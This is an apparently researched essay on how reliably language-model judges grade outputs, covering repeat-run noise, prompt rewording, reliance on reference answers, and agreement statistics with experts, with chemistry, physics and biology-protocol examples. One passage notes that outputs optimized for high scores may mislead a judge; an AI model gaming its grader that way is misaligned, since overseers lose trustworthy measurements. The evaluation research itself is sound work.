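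The difference would matter a lot in use. If an agent really succeeded half the time, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a measured success rate of 62.5% with Opus as the judge and about 44% with Gemini, even though both judges were 81.25% accurate.

With 16 transcripts of each kind, however, the difference between these two judges could be due to chance. They differ by three transcripts in each group. Even if those three were their only disagreements, two equally strict judges would have all three go the same way a quarter of the time. The verifier could also have made mistakes, in which case some of Gemini's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

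### Noise from repeated grading

A judge can give different verdicts on the same text. If it accepts a borderline answer on 90% of runs, and grades the original and a reworded copy once each, the two verdicts will differ 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$) even if the wording has no effect. A tester can therefore attribute to the rewording only the changes beyond those that occur when the judge grades identical text twice.

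In MAWILE's demonstration, 4.0% of verdicts changed on identical text, but the share can be much higher. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one for that question. More than 20% differed for about a quarter of the questions. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so position bias may explain some of the changes.

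A majority vote over repeated runs reduces the noise but can require many runs. Yagubyan found that a majority vote took 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable questions.

The noise also depends on the task. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran several judges three times on the same material. On MT-Bench conversations, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When it graded summaries, it was consistent about coherence but not about fluency. A consistency rate measured on one task or criterion therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

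Much of this noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran identical prompts five times. Agreement between runs (kappa) fell from 0.89 with the temperature almost at zero to 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

Random variation affects average scores less than counts of changed verdicts, because it raises some scores and lowers others. It is therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between the controls in the QFANG study. But a tester would need repeat runs to know whether the judge penalized a particular synonym.

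### Rewording the instructions

All the edits so far change only the answer, but a tester can also keep the answer fixed and reword the judge's instructions. A judge that is sensitive to the wording of answers can be unfair to a model that uses different names from the reference. If a judge is sensitive to the wording of its instructions, two laboratories could grade the same answers with equivalent prompts and get different results. Oracle controls test only for sensitivity to the wording of answers, since the judge gets the same prompt for every control.

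*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how rewording the judge's prompt affects its grades, using 880 items and 25 judges. For example, one prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". Each judge graded every item twice with each of two wordings. The effect of rewording is the agreement between repeats of the same wording minus the agreement between the two wordings.

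The average adverse effect was 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It was 5.7 points when they judged whether statements were true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest effect that matters in practice. Only the effects on coherence ratings and judgments of truth were reliably above 2 points once the analysis allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

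Much of the effect on coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small changes. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the effect fell to 7.4 points. On a 100-point scale like the one in the QFANG study, the exact score could change very often but only slightly, so the size of the changes would be more informative than their frequency.

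Subtracting the repeat-run noise has a side effect, which is that it can make a noisy judge look stable. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a judge gives verdict $k$ to an item under the two wordings. The expected cost for that item is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

Suppose a rewording lowers a judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 80%. If the judge always gives the same verdict on identical text, one item in ten changes from accepted to rejected, and agreement between the two wordings is 10 points lower than the average agreement between repeated runs of the same wording. If the judge instead accepts each item on 90% of runs with the first wording and 80% with the second, the gap is only 1 point. The acceptance rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but random variation between runs hides most of the effect in the second.

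The same thing happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly. On coherence, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured loss from rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. The judge seemed less sensitive to wording, but it had become less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from a result if the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

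Subasic and colleagues tested five judge models on five wordings of each prompt, with the temperature near zero. Agreement fell from 0.89 with a fixed prompt to 0.40 when the wording varied, averaged across their table of results, though they report 0.24 in the text. Agreement was higher when the task had a clear standard. It averaged 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from the evidence, and 0.28 when they rated open-ended replies.

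Some of this disagreement may be justified, because the prompts were not perfectly equivalent. One asks whether a reply is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. People who compared the prompts rated how similar the tasks were at 76 out of 100 on average. However, human graders who used these same prompts reached an agreement of 0.80 (on a measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1), so these differences seem to affect people much less.

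Rewording can also change which model ranks highest. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with each of the five prompts. On factual questions from the SQuAD dataset, a model's rank changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts, while on one set of everyday dialogues the ranking never changed. Individual scores, however, were steadier on factual tasks. The four models may have been closer in quality on the factual questions, so small score changes were enough to reorder them.

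*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether a safety judge's verdicts change only when the meaning of its written policy changes. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should. Moving the exceptions to a different place in the policy, which should make no difference, still changed 6% to 9%. The meaningful changes had several times the effect of the meaningless ones, so the paper's conclusion that the judges cannot distinguish the two is too strong. But a developer who only reorganizes a policy could still see a noticeable share of verdicts change.

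## Does passing the controls show that the judge understands the procedure?

A judge can pass both kinds of control without being able to tell whether a procedure would work. Each control in the organic-synthesis study was a lightly altered copy of the reference, which the judge could see. The judge could therefore compare the two texts and check only whether the substances were the same, whatever their names, and whether the steps came in the same order. That would be enough to pass, because every planted error changed a substance or the order of the steps, and the synonyms changed neither.

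Neither check requires understanding the reaction. A good dictionary of chemical names is enough to match synonyms and to show that a nonsensical reagent is a different compound. It is harder for a chemist to judge whether a different compound would work just as well, and these controls don't seem to include such a case.

### Evidence that judges rely on comparison

Some judges depend heavily on finding the answer in the text they are given. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that check the values an AI agent passes to other software. For example, when an agent books a rental car, a judge can check that the vehicle number is right before the booking goes through.

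In 257 test cases, the correct value was in a list with seven wrong ones, and each of four judges saw only the first part of the list. When that part included the correct value, the judges had a 92% to almost 100% chance of scoring a correct value above a wrong one. When the correct value was in the hidden part, the chance fell to between 40% and 49%, although a judge that only lacked information should have been at about 50%. The chance was only 27% to 40% when the comparison was with the wrong value that stayed visible, so the judges usually preferred a visible wrong value to a hidden correct one.

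Ma and colleagues also tested the judges on 59 wrong values, showing them passages from the agent's history that happened to contain those values. Three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, but the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two. All four are fairly small or specialized models, and the general-purpose ones answered without reasoning first. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort may be much harder to mislead.

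### When comparison is enough

This objection has two good replies. The first is that the comparison takes some skill and subject knowledge. The judge has to recognize different names for the same chemical and decide how much each difference matters. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo rarely penalized ordering errors even when it could see the original answer, whereas the GPT-5 judge penalized swapped steps heavily. Models can also find some errors without a reference, as Ghafouri's judges did with tenfold overdoses.

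The second reply is that if the reference is good, the judge may only need to compare answers with it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested this by removing parts of the grading instructions for twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, but fell to 0.628 when the judges had neither. With the full rubric, inexpensive models gave nearly the same scores as the strongest ones. No human marked the answers, so the study does not show whether the judges would agree with examiners.

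*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of why the official answer matters so much. Suppose that a question has one right answer. A judge without a reference has to work out its own answer and check whether the graded one matches. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge's own answer is right. If there are $k$ possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, its sensitivity and specificity are

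$$q_1 = c, \qquad q_0 = 1 - \frac{1-c}{k-1}.$$

With four options and $c = 0.7$, the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. Given the right answer, it could do both 100% of the time without being any better at the subject. The Taiwanese results fit this model. Without the official answers, the judges could still tell good answers from bad on a math question they could solve themselves, but largely could not on questions they could only check against the key.

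This reply supports using a reference, but it also limits what the controls can show. If weak and strong models grade equally well when they can see the reference answer, passing a test with that answer provided reveals little about how much chemistry the judge knows. That knowledge matters more when the reference is wrong, when a good procedure differs from it, or when an error is hard to spot.

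### Physics answers marked with true and false solutions

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reference answer is wrong. Five models marked 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The researchers compared the models' marks with the majority mark of three people at Durham University.

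Each model marked the answers blind (without a solution), with the official solution, and with a false solution. The team had DeepSeek-V3.2 create the false solutions by altering the official ones, for example by reversing a sign or changing a number by a factor of ten. The table shows the average difference between the model's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available. For comparison, the individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 5.1% on average.

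| Judge | Blind (%) | Official solution (%) | False solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |
| Average mark of all five | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.6 |

The official solution made every model more accurate. The false solution made every model's errors about two to three and a half times as large as they were with no solution. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the models deducted roughly 29% to 60% of the marks on average with the false solution, compared with 4% to 12% with the official solution or none. For five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

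However, the models probably used some of their own knowledge of physics rather than only comparing texts. Most of these questions were worth only one or two marks, so a judge that only matched answers to the false solution should have given correct answers very little credit. The models gave them between 40% and 71% of the marks, although some false solutions may have left enough of the original intact for correct answers to earn marks by matching it. The models' average marks still followed the human ranking fairly well, with a correlation of 0.772, compared with 0.849 when they marked blind and 0.885 with the official solution.

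Some of the deference comes from the prompt, which instructed the models to mark by comparison with the solution and to be strict, but also to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct. The human markers never worked from false solutions, so we don't know how well people would have done with the same instructions. But the GPT-5 judge of chemical procedures received a similar instruction, to treat the reference as the gold standard, so it may defer in the same way.

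More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. The models in the main experiment gave marks without writing out their reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step, its error with a false solution fell from 36.9% to 25.3%, but this was still more than twice its blind error with the same instruction (10.8%). DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons before it answers, did worse than V3.2 with false solutions, at 39.1%.

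The study also had the models mark 771 answers to Durham exam questions without reference solutions, because the university does not release them. Their average error was 20% to 25% of the available marks. On 1,400 scientific plots, the three models that could read images ranked the work much as people did, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91, although their only guide was a general scale from 0 to 5.

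The third kind was 275 short essays, grouped into 55 scripts of five. The models marked these blind, with written guidance, and with both guidance and example essays that showed the human marks. The examples reduced the error of the models' average mark from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, but the correlation between that average and the human ranking stayed close to zero in all three conditions. The models had learned what marks were typical without getting better at telling good essays from bad ones. The human markers hardly agreed with each other on the ranking, so there was little consensus for the models to match.

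### When judges ignore the reference

Some judges have the opposite problem. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to short factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. A judge that followed instructions would therefore accept an answer that matched the wrong reference. Many judges relied on their own knowledge instead. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy by this standard fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was replaced with a random term of the same type.

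The two studies are compatible if judges tend to follow a reference unless they can easily tell that it is wrong. A model may have memorized a well-known fact, but it usually has to work out the answer to a physics problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also found that judges were more likely to accept a wrong reference if it was plausible or if the question concerned a fact that changes quickly. A patent procedure for an obscure compound is probably more like the physics problems, since few models will have memorized the best way to make it.

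GPT-5, which judged the chemical procedures, almost always followed the reference in this study. Its accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets of questions, even with random replacements. That is a good result in a test of following instructions, but in chemistry, following the reference this closely could lead GPT-5 to penalize a procedure that improves on the patent.

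### A patent with a 4% yield

Liu and colleagues give an example where this could happen. A patent describes making a carbamate by adding an isocyanate, a very reactive type of compound, to an alcohol. The two react one to one, but the patent uses 1.36 millimoles of isocyanate for 0.27 millimoles of alcohol, about five times as much as the reaction needs. The yield was only 4%. Liu and colleagues argue that the leftover isocyanate reacts with water during the workup and forms by-products that make the product harder to purify.

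QFANG proposed using far less isocyanate. The amount in its reasoning is 1.2 equivalents, or 20% more than the alcohol, but the quantities in its procedure work out to about 1.1. It also changed the solvent and added a catalyst. Liu and colleagues present these changes as evidence that QFANG can correct flawed procedures in its training data.

They do not report a judge's score for QFANG's version, so the risk that the judge would penalize it is an inference. A judge that treated the patent as correct could deduct points for the core reaction, because the proportions differ, and for the conditions. A judge that used its own knowledge might instead identify the large excess as a problem, especially since the reference includes the 4% yield, and score QFANG's version highly.

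It is also uncertain whether QFANG's version is better, because Liu and colleagues do not report testing it in a laboratory. The patent's chemists warmed the mixture to 40 °C and left it overnight, so they may have used extra isocyanate because the reaction was slow. They may also have lost some of the product in purification, which is easy to do at such a small scale. Even so, the example shows why a patent is a questionable gold standard. Liu and colleagues themselves say some patent procedures are written to protect intellectual property rather than to help others reproduce the work.

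### Correct procedures that differ from the reference

A reference can be good without being the only correct answer. Liu and colleagues asked QFANG for two procedures for the same amide coupling, a reaction that joins an acid to an amine. When they asked for low cost, the procedure used the reagents EDCI and HOBt and a reaction time of 16 hours. When they asked for the highest purity, it used the more expensive HATU with a base called DIPEA and a reaction time of two hours. They consider both procedures valid and say there is no single best one. If a patent used EDCI, a judge would need some knowledge of chemistry to recognize that HATU is also suitable, and the reported controls do not test for that knowledge.

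Studies of other tasks suggest that judges often reject correct answers that the reference does not cover. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers to factual questions that judges had graded using only references. The judges wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A group of 26 answers were wrong according to the references but correct according to human annotators. Judges gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 when they had only the references, and 0.65 to 0.78 when they had relevant facts to consult.

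However, showing the judge more than the reference does not always help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on article summaries, a task with many possible correct answers. A judge that saw both the article and a reference summary had a false-positive rate of 70%, 39 percentage points higher than with the article alone, because the reference led it to treat correct sentences as errors. The effect may be smaller for laboratory procedures, which can vary less than summaries, but a procedure can still differ from its reference in many ways and be correct.

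The physics results show the same problem on a smaller scale. On answers that deserved full marks, the models' average mark was off by 7.9% without a solution and 8.4% with the official one, so the solution did not help them recognize correct work. The number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12, but these counts are too small to show that the solution caused the increase. In one such case, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook answer was 9.4.

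A reference can also change whether a judge is too harsh or too generous. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), one judge marked 570 computer-science exams an average of 1.78 points too low with the reference solution and about 3.30 points too high without it. The solution still reduced the judge's average error from 4.13 points to 3.34.

### Subtle errors

The physics study also shows how a plausible mistake can get past several models at once. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 calculated the force from the water, about 4.2 million newtons, but left out the pressure of the air above it, which brings the total to 28 million. All five models gave this answer full marks when they marked it blind. In 13 such cases, every model gave full marks to an answer that the human markers gave zero, compared with only two when the models had the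 official solutions.

This kind of error is easy to catch with a reference because the final number is different. Errors in a chemical procedure can be harder to catch this way. Two correct procedures for the same reaction can use different quantities throughout if one makes a larger batch, so the judge has to compare proportions instead of quantities. For example, QFANG's carbamate procedure starts with 100 mg of the alcohol, while the patent uses 70 mg.

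A procedure can also contradict itself. QFANG usually gives both the mass of a substance and the number of moles, and if the two do not match, at least one is wrong. A judge might need to calculate the molecular weight to detect the mismatch. Liu and colleagues say that future versions of their training reward may check for this, which implies that the current version does not. Their controls do not test whether the judge detects such mismatches, and a judge that can spot a nonsensical reagent may not do this arithmetic.

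A judge may pass a fixed set of controls and still be misled by outputs optimized to get high scores from it. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) suggests that this may be more likely when the grading rubric is not based on a source text.

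## What does agreement with human experts add?

A control contains only the errors a tester planted, but a model's own procedure may combine a slightly wrong temperature, a vague workup and an inconsistent quantity. Experts who grade a random sample of real outputs see such faults about as often as the model produces them. Liu and colleagues report no expert grades for their judge, but other studies of laboratory and synthesis procedures do.

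One of these studies suggests that planted errors can be easier to identify than natural ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present LabCompiler, software that repairs faulty biology protocols and converts them into instructions for laboratory machines. They tested it on 2,000 protocols with planted errors and on 259 protocols from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, in which experts had found errors made by the teams. LabCompiler identified the type of error in 66.9% of the planted cases and 54.4% of the natural ones. The gap almost disappeared when the software could also draw on lessons from earlier repairs, and repair quality did not differ consistently between the two sets. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the task was to repair errors and people had made them.

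Expert grading can also test whether a judge's priorities match the profession's. A control may show that a judge deducts points for a wrong reagent, but not whether a chemist would deduct as many. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found such a mismatch in German hospital documents. They chose a judge for its close alignment with clinicians, but on a five-point scale it rated the conciseness of report summaries 1.31 points too high on average, their accuracy 0.66 points too high, and their thoroughness 0.48 points too low. Such a judge could still pass both kinds of control if it lowered its scores when it found a planted error.

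The weights of a rubric are harder to test. If experts and the judge both use a rubric that gives 40 points to the core reaction and 30 to the workup, they may agree perfectly even if those weights are wrong. To test the weights, experts would have to rate each procedure overall, without the rubric. In the three main studies of laboratory and synthesis procedures described below, the experts used the same criteria as the judge, so the results are better evidence of how well the judge applies its rubric than of whether the rubric is right.

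### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and an expert give the same verdict. It can be high just because most of the answers are good. Suppose that both grade 100 procedures as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 86 | 4 |
| Expert rejects | 9 | 1 |

They agree on 87 of the 100, but the judge caught only one of the ten procedures that the expert rejected.

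Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the agreement is than chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here the expert accepts 90% of the procedures and the judge 95%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 85.5% and both reject 0.5%, so $p_e$ is 0.86. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.07, which is barely better than chance.

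Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. For scores with several levels, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a weighted version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, being two levels off counts four times as much as being one level off.

Kappa also depends on what share of the answers are bad, so comparing values from different datasets is risky. If half the procedures are bad, a judge that accepts 90% of good procedures and rejects 80% of bad ones has 85% raw agreement with a perfect expert and a kappa of 0.70. If only a tenth are bad, the same judge's raw agreement rises to 89% but its kappa falls to 0.53.

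For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between the graders. A common version, ICC(2,1), also falls if one grader is consistently stricter than the other. Suppose an expert gives five procedures 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and the judge gives them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The ordinary correlation is 1, but ICC(2,1) is 0.56.

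The right statistic depends on how the judge will be used. A judge that is always 20 points too strict can still rank models correctly, but it will fail good procedures against a fixed pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports correlations, the average size of the judge's errors, and kappa for pass/fail decisions.

### How far raw agreement and kappa can differ

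Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had picked the better of two chatbot replies or declared a tie, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement (counting a kappa of 1 as 100 points).

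Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between their 85% raw agreement and their kappa of 0.48 to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. They assume that chance would produce agreement a third of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.78.

Ties probably explain much of the rest. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement without the comparisons that people had called ties, but they seem to have included those comparisons in kappa. Suppose people declared a tie in a fifth of the comparisons and a judge never did. If the judge agreed with them on 85% of the other comparisons, its agreement over all comparisons would be 68% and kappa would be about 0.47. The low kappas may therefore be due more to judges failing to recognize ties than to their other verdicts matching people's by chance.

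The gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks. It averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, and about 10 on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. The judges' ranking also changed. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so good agreement on one kind of material is weak evidence of good agreement on another.

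The study also shows why a judge's agreement with itself can't replace agreement with people. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge when regrading the same pairs, with a reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it also had the strongest position bias. When each pair appeared in both orders, it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time. The judges date from April 2026 or earlier, and the researchers turned off or restricted reasoning where they could, so current judges with reasoning enabled may do better.

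### LabCompiler and the problem with averages

Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded LabCompiler's output. For example, a protocol repair received 2 points if it fully fixed the error, 1 if it had a minor flaw, and 0 if it left the error in place or introduced a serious new one. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores and converted them to a 0–100 scale.

To check these scores, Li and colleagues recruited eight biologists with three to five years of relevant experience. The biologists graded 30% of the responses with the judges' rubrics. Two biologists scored each of these responses independently, without knowing which model had written it or how the judges had scored it. Across the tasks, the difference between the average expert score and the average judge score ranged from −1.6 to +1.8 percentage points.

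The design is careful, and the result shows that the judges were neither much too strict nor much too lenient overall. But it is little evidence that the judges and experts agreed on individual responses. Suppose the experts give full marks to half of 100 repairs and zero to the other half, and the judges do the same. Both averages are 50, whether the judges chose the same half as the experts or the opposite half. In describing the expert check, Li and colleagues report no kappa, ICC or other measure of agreement on single responses.

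Even small differences in the averages can matter when systems are close. On planted errors, the basic version of LabCompiler scored only 1.5 points higher for its repairs than the best model without the software. If the judges scored every system 1.8 points too high, this lead would be unaffected, but if they scored some systems too high and not others, it could disappear. This is a real concern because Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a judge and one of the models being compared. The experts graded responses from every model, but Li and colleagues do not report how the experts' and judges' scores differed for each one. The version of LabCompiler with lessons from earlier repairs led by 8.6 points, which is much harder to explain by uneven judging.

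Judges can be much better at ranking models than at grading single answers. *Beyond Accuracy: A Diagnostic Benchmark for Hypothesis-Driven Experiment Planning in LLM Agents* (2026) had two researchers with chemistry training grade 60 written lines of reasoning. For predictive reasoning, the judge's average scores for each model correlated with the two experts' at 0.86 and 0.92, but its scores for individual texts correlated with theirs at only 0.59 and 0.72. The correlation between the two experts also fell, from 0.94 to 0.65. One would expect these drops if many of the disagreements on single texts are random and cancel out in the averages.

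An earlier RAND report on grading laboratory protocols, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), is more tentative than LabCompiler. Persaud, Lee and colleagues found preliminary evidence that their automated grader matched human experts when both used the same rubrics. They say they need a more rigorous study to be sure, and that they still have to address problems in rubric design, including how to handle the order of steps. Agreement alone might not reveal such a problem. If a rubric gives credit for each correct step regardless of order, experts and the judge can both follow it faithfully and give a scrambled protocol a high score.

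### LeMat-Synth: close averages, poor agreement

*LeMat-Synth* (Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of detail that LabCompiler's comparison lacks. Its software uses language models to extract synthesis procedures from materials science papers into structured records. The judge checks whether a record matches the paper, not whether the synthesis would work.

Eleven experts scored 80 procedures from 36 papers from 1 to 5 on each of seven criteria, and the overall score was the average of the seven. The table compares these scores with those of four judges. It leaves out each judge's scores for its own extractions, since some judges favor their own work.

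| Judge | Average difference from experts | Rank correlation | ICC(2,1) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.30 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.45 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.57 | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.04 |

Qwen's average score was the closest to the experts', 0.13 points too low, but its scores for individual records were only weakly related to theirs. Comparing only the averages would have made it look like the best judge.

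By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest ICC, partly because it was much too lenient, but it came closest to the experts' ranking of the four models that had extracted the records. Four models are too few to prove much about its ability to rank. All four judges, like the experts, ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the best extractor.

The agreement figures are also imprecise, because each judge's result rests on only 19 or 20 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best ICC, 0.28, but its 95% margin of error was also about 0.28, so even this result is hard to distinguish from no agreement. Lederbauer and colleagues calculated these margins by resampling whole papers, because records from the same paper are not independent and resampling them individually would have overstated the precision.

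Poor agreement on single records matters because the researchers used the judge to select individual records. They chose DeepSeek-V3.2 to grade the full collection, largely because Claude would have cost too much, and put records that scored above 3.25 and had more than one step into a "high-quality" subset. About 30,000 of the 58,000 records qualified. With an ICC of only 0.17, the judge probably wrongly included or excluded many records.

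One record shows how the rubric can hide a serious error. In the paper, the researchers grew a crystal by the floating-zone technique, but the record listed the method as flux growth, a different process. The expert overall score was still 4.5 out of 5, while the judges' scores ranged from 2.5 to 4.9. The expert score could be this high even if nobody overlooked the mistake, because the rubric weights seven criteria equally, and a record that gets 1.5 on one and 5 on the other six averages 4.5.

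### AlchemyBench: agreement on the total, but not on feasibility

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, tested judges on a task closer to QFANG's. In their benchmark, AlchemyBench, a model writes a recipe for making a material, including the ingredients, equipment and steps. Eight materials scientists graded 20 recipes by two models, and Kim and colleagues also report results for just the three who were most confident in their grades.

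The table shows how well the experts agreed with each other (ICC) and how well the November version of GPT-4o agreed with their consensus (correlation). It omits two criteria about how to test the finished material.

| Criterion | ICC, all eight | ICC, confident three | GPT-4o with all eight | GPT-4o with confident three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
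| Complete procedure | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Procedure similar to reference | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Procedure feasible in a lab | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.75 with the experts' scores, while BLEU had no clear relation to them. But the judge and the experts did not agree at all on whether a recipe would be feasible, which is probably what a laboratory most wants to know. The eight experts could not agree on feasibility either, so their consensus was a poor standard. However, the judge's scores were also unrelated to those of the three confident experts, who did agree with each other. The judge did better at rating how similar a procedure was to the reference, which fits the concern that judges may compare texts well without being able to assess whether a procedure works.

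The experts' ICCs are less impressive than they look because they describe the reliability of a group's average, not of one person's score. If the average of $k$ experts has reliability $R$, the reliability of a single expert is

$$r = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R}.$$

The overall ICC of 0.68 for eight experts therefore corresponds to only 0.21 for one. For the confident three, 0.75 corresponds to 0.50.

Confidence is also a questionable way to choose the best experts. The three most confident were all master's students, while the least confident group included two PhD candidates. The groups' specialties differed too, so the recipes may have been closer to what the confident group knew.

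With only 20 recipes, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.46 to 0.90, even assuming the recipes are independent. An earlier version of GPT-4o agreed better with the three confident experts (0.80) but worse with all eight (0.61). The data can't show which version is the better judge.

### When the experts are the problem

AlchemyBench's experts needed an average of 23 minutes to grade each recipe, so even this small test took them about 61 hours. At that pace, one person would need almost ten working weeks to grade 1,000 recipes. Pakull and colleagues also say that the cost of expert grading limited their sample sizes.

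Because experts disagree, a judge is commonly considered good enough if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature surveys, the judge's average kappa with experts was 0.65, compared with 0.70 between experts and about zero for random scores. This is a strong result because the experts agreed fairly well with each other.

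The same standard means much less when experts agree poorly. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts who graded software tools for medical research had an ICC of only 0.30, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average. The paper suggests that an automated grader with a similar level of disagreement could be a credible substitute for a first check. But a grader could match that level of disagreement and still often be wrong, because the experts' scores are such an unreliable measure of quality.

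The way researchers combine expert opinions can also greatly change the measured agreement. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert becomes easier as the panel grows, because the judge has more opinions to match.

Pakull and colleagues report that LLM judges scoring single texts diverged most from clinicians when the clinicians were unanimous. However, they compared whole distributions of scores, and this measure is stricter when all the clinicians chose the same score. The judges' errors were slightly smaller on average when clinicians agreed more. A stronger finding is that replacing the clinicians with the selected judge changed 57.2% of the ratings, mostly in a consistent direction for each criterion.

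Experts can also overlook errors, and an agreement statistic then penalizes a judge that finds them. Suppose that 20 of 100 procedures contain a serious error and the expert catches 15. A perfect judge would reject all 20, so it would seem to raise five false alarms, and its kappa would be 0.83. A judge that missed the same five errors as the expert would have a kappa of 1. If a tester had planted those five errors, the tester would know they were real and could tell that the first judge was better.
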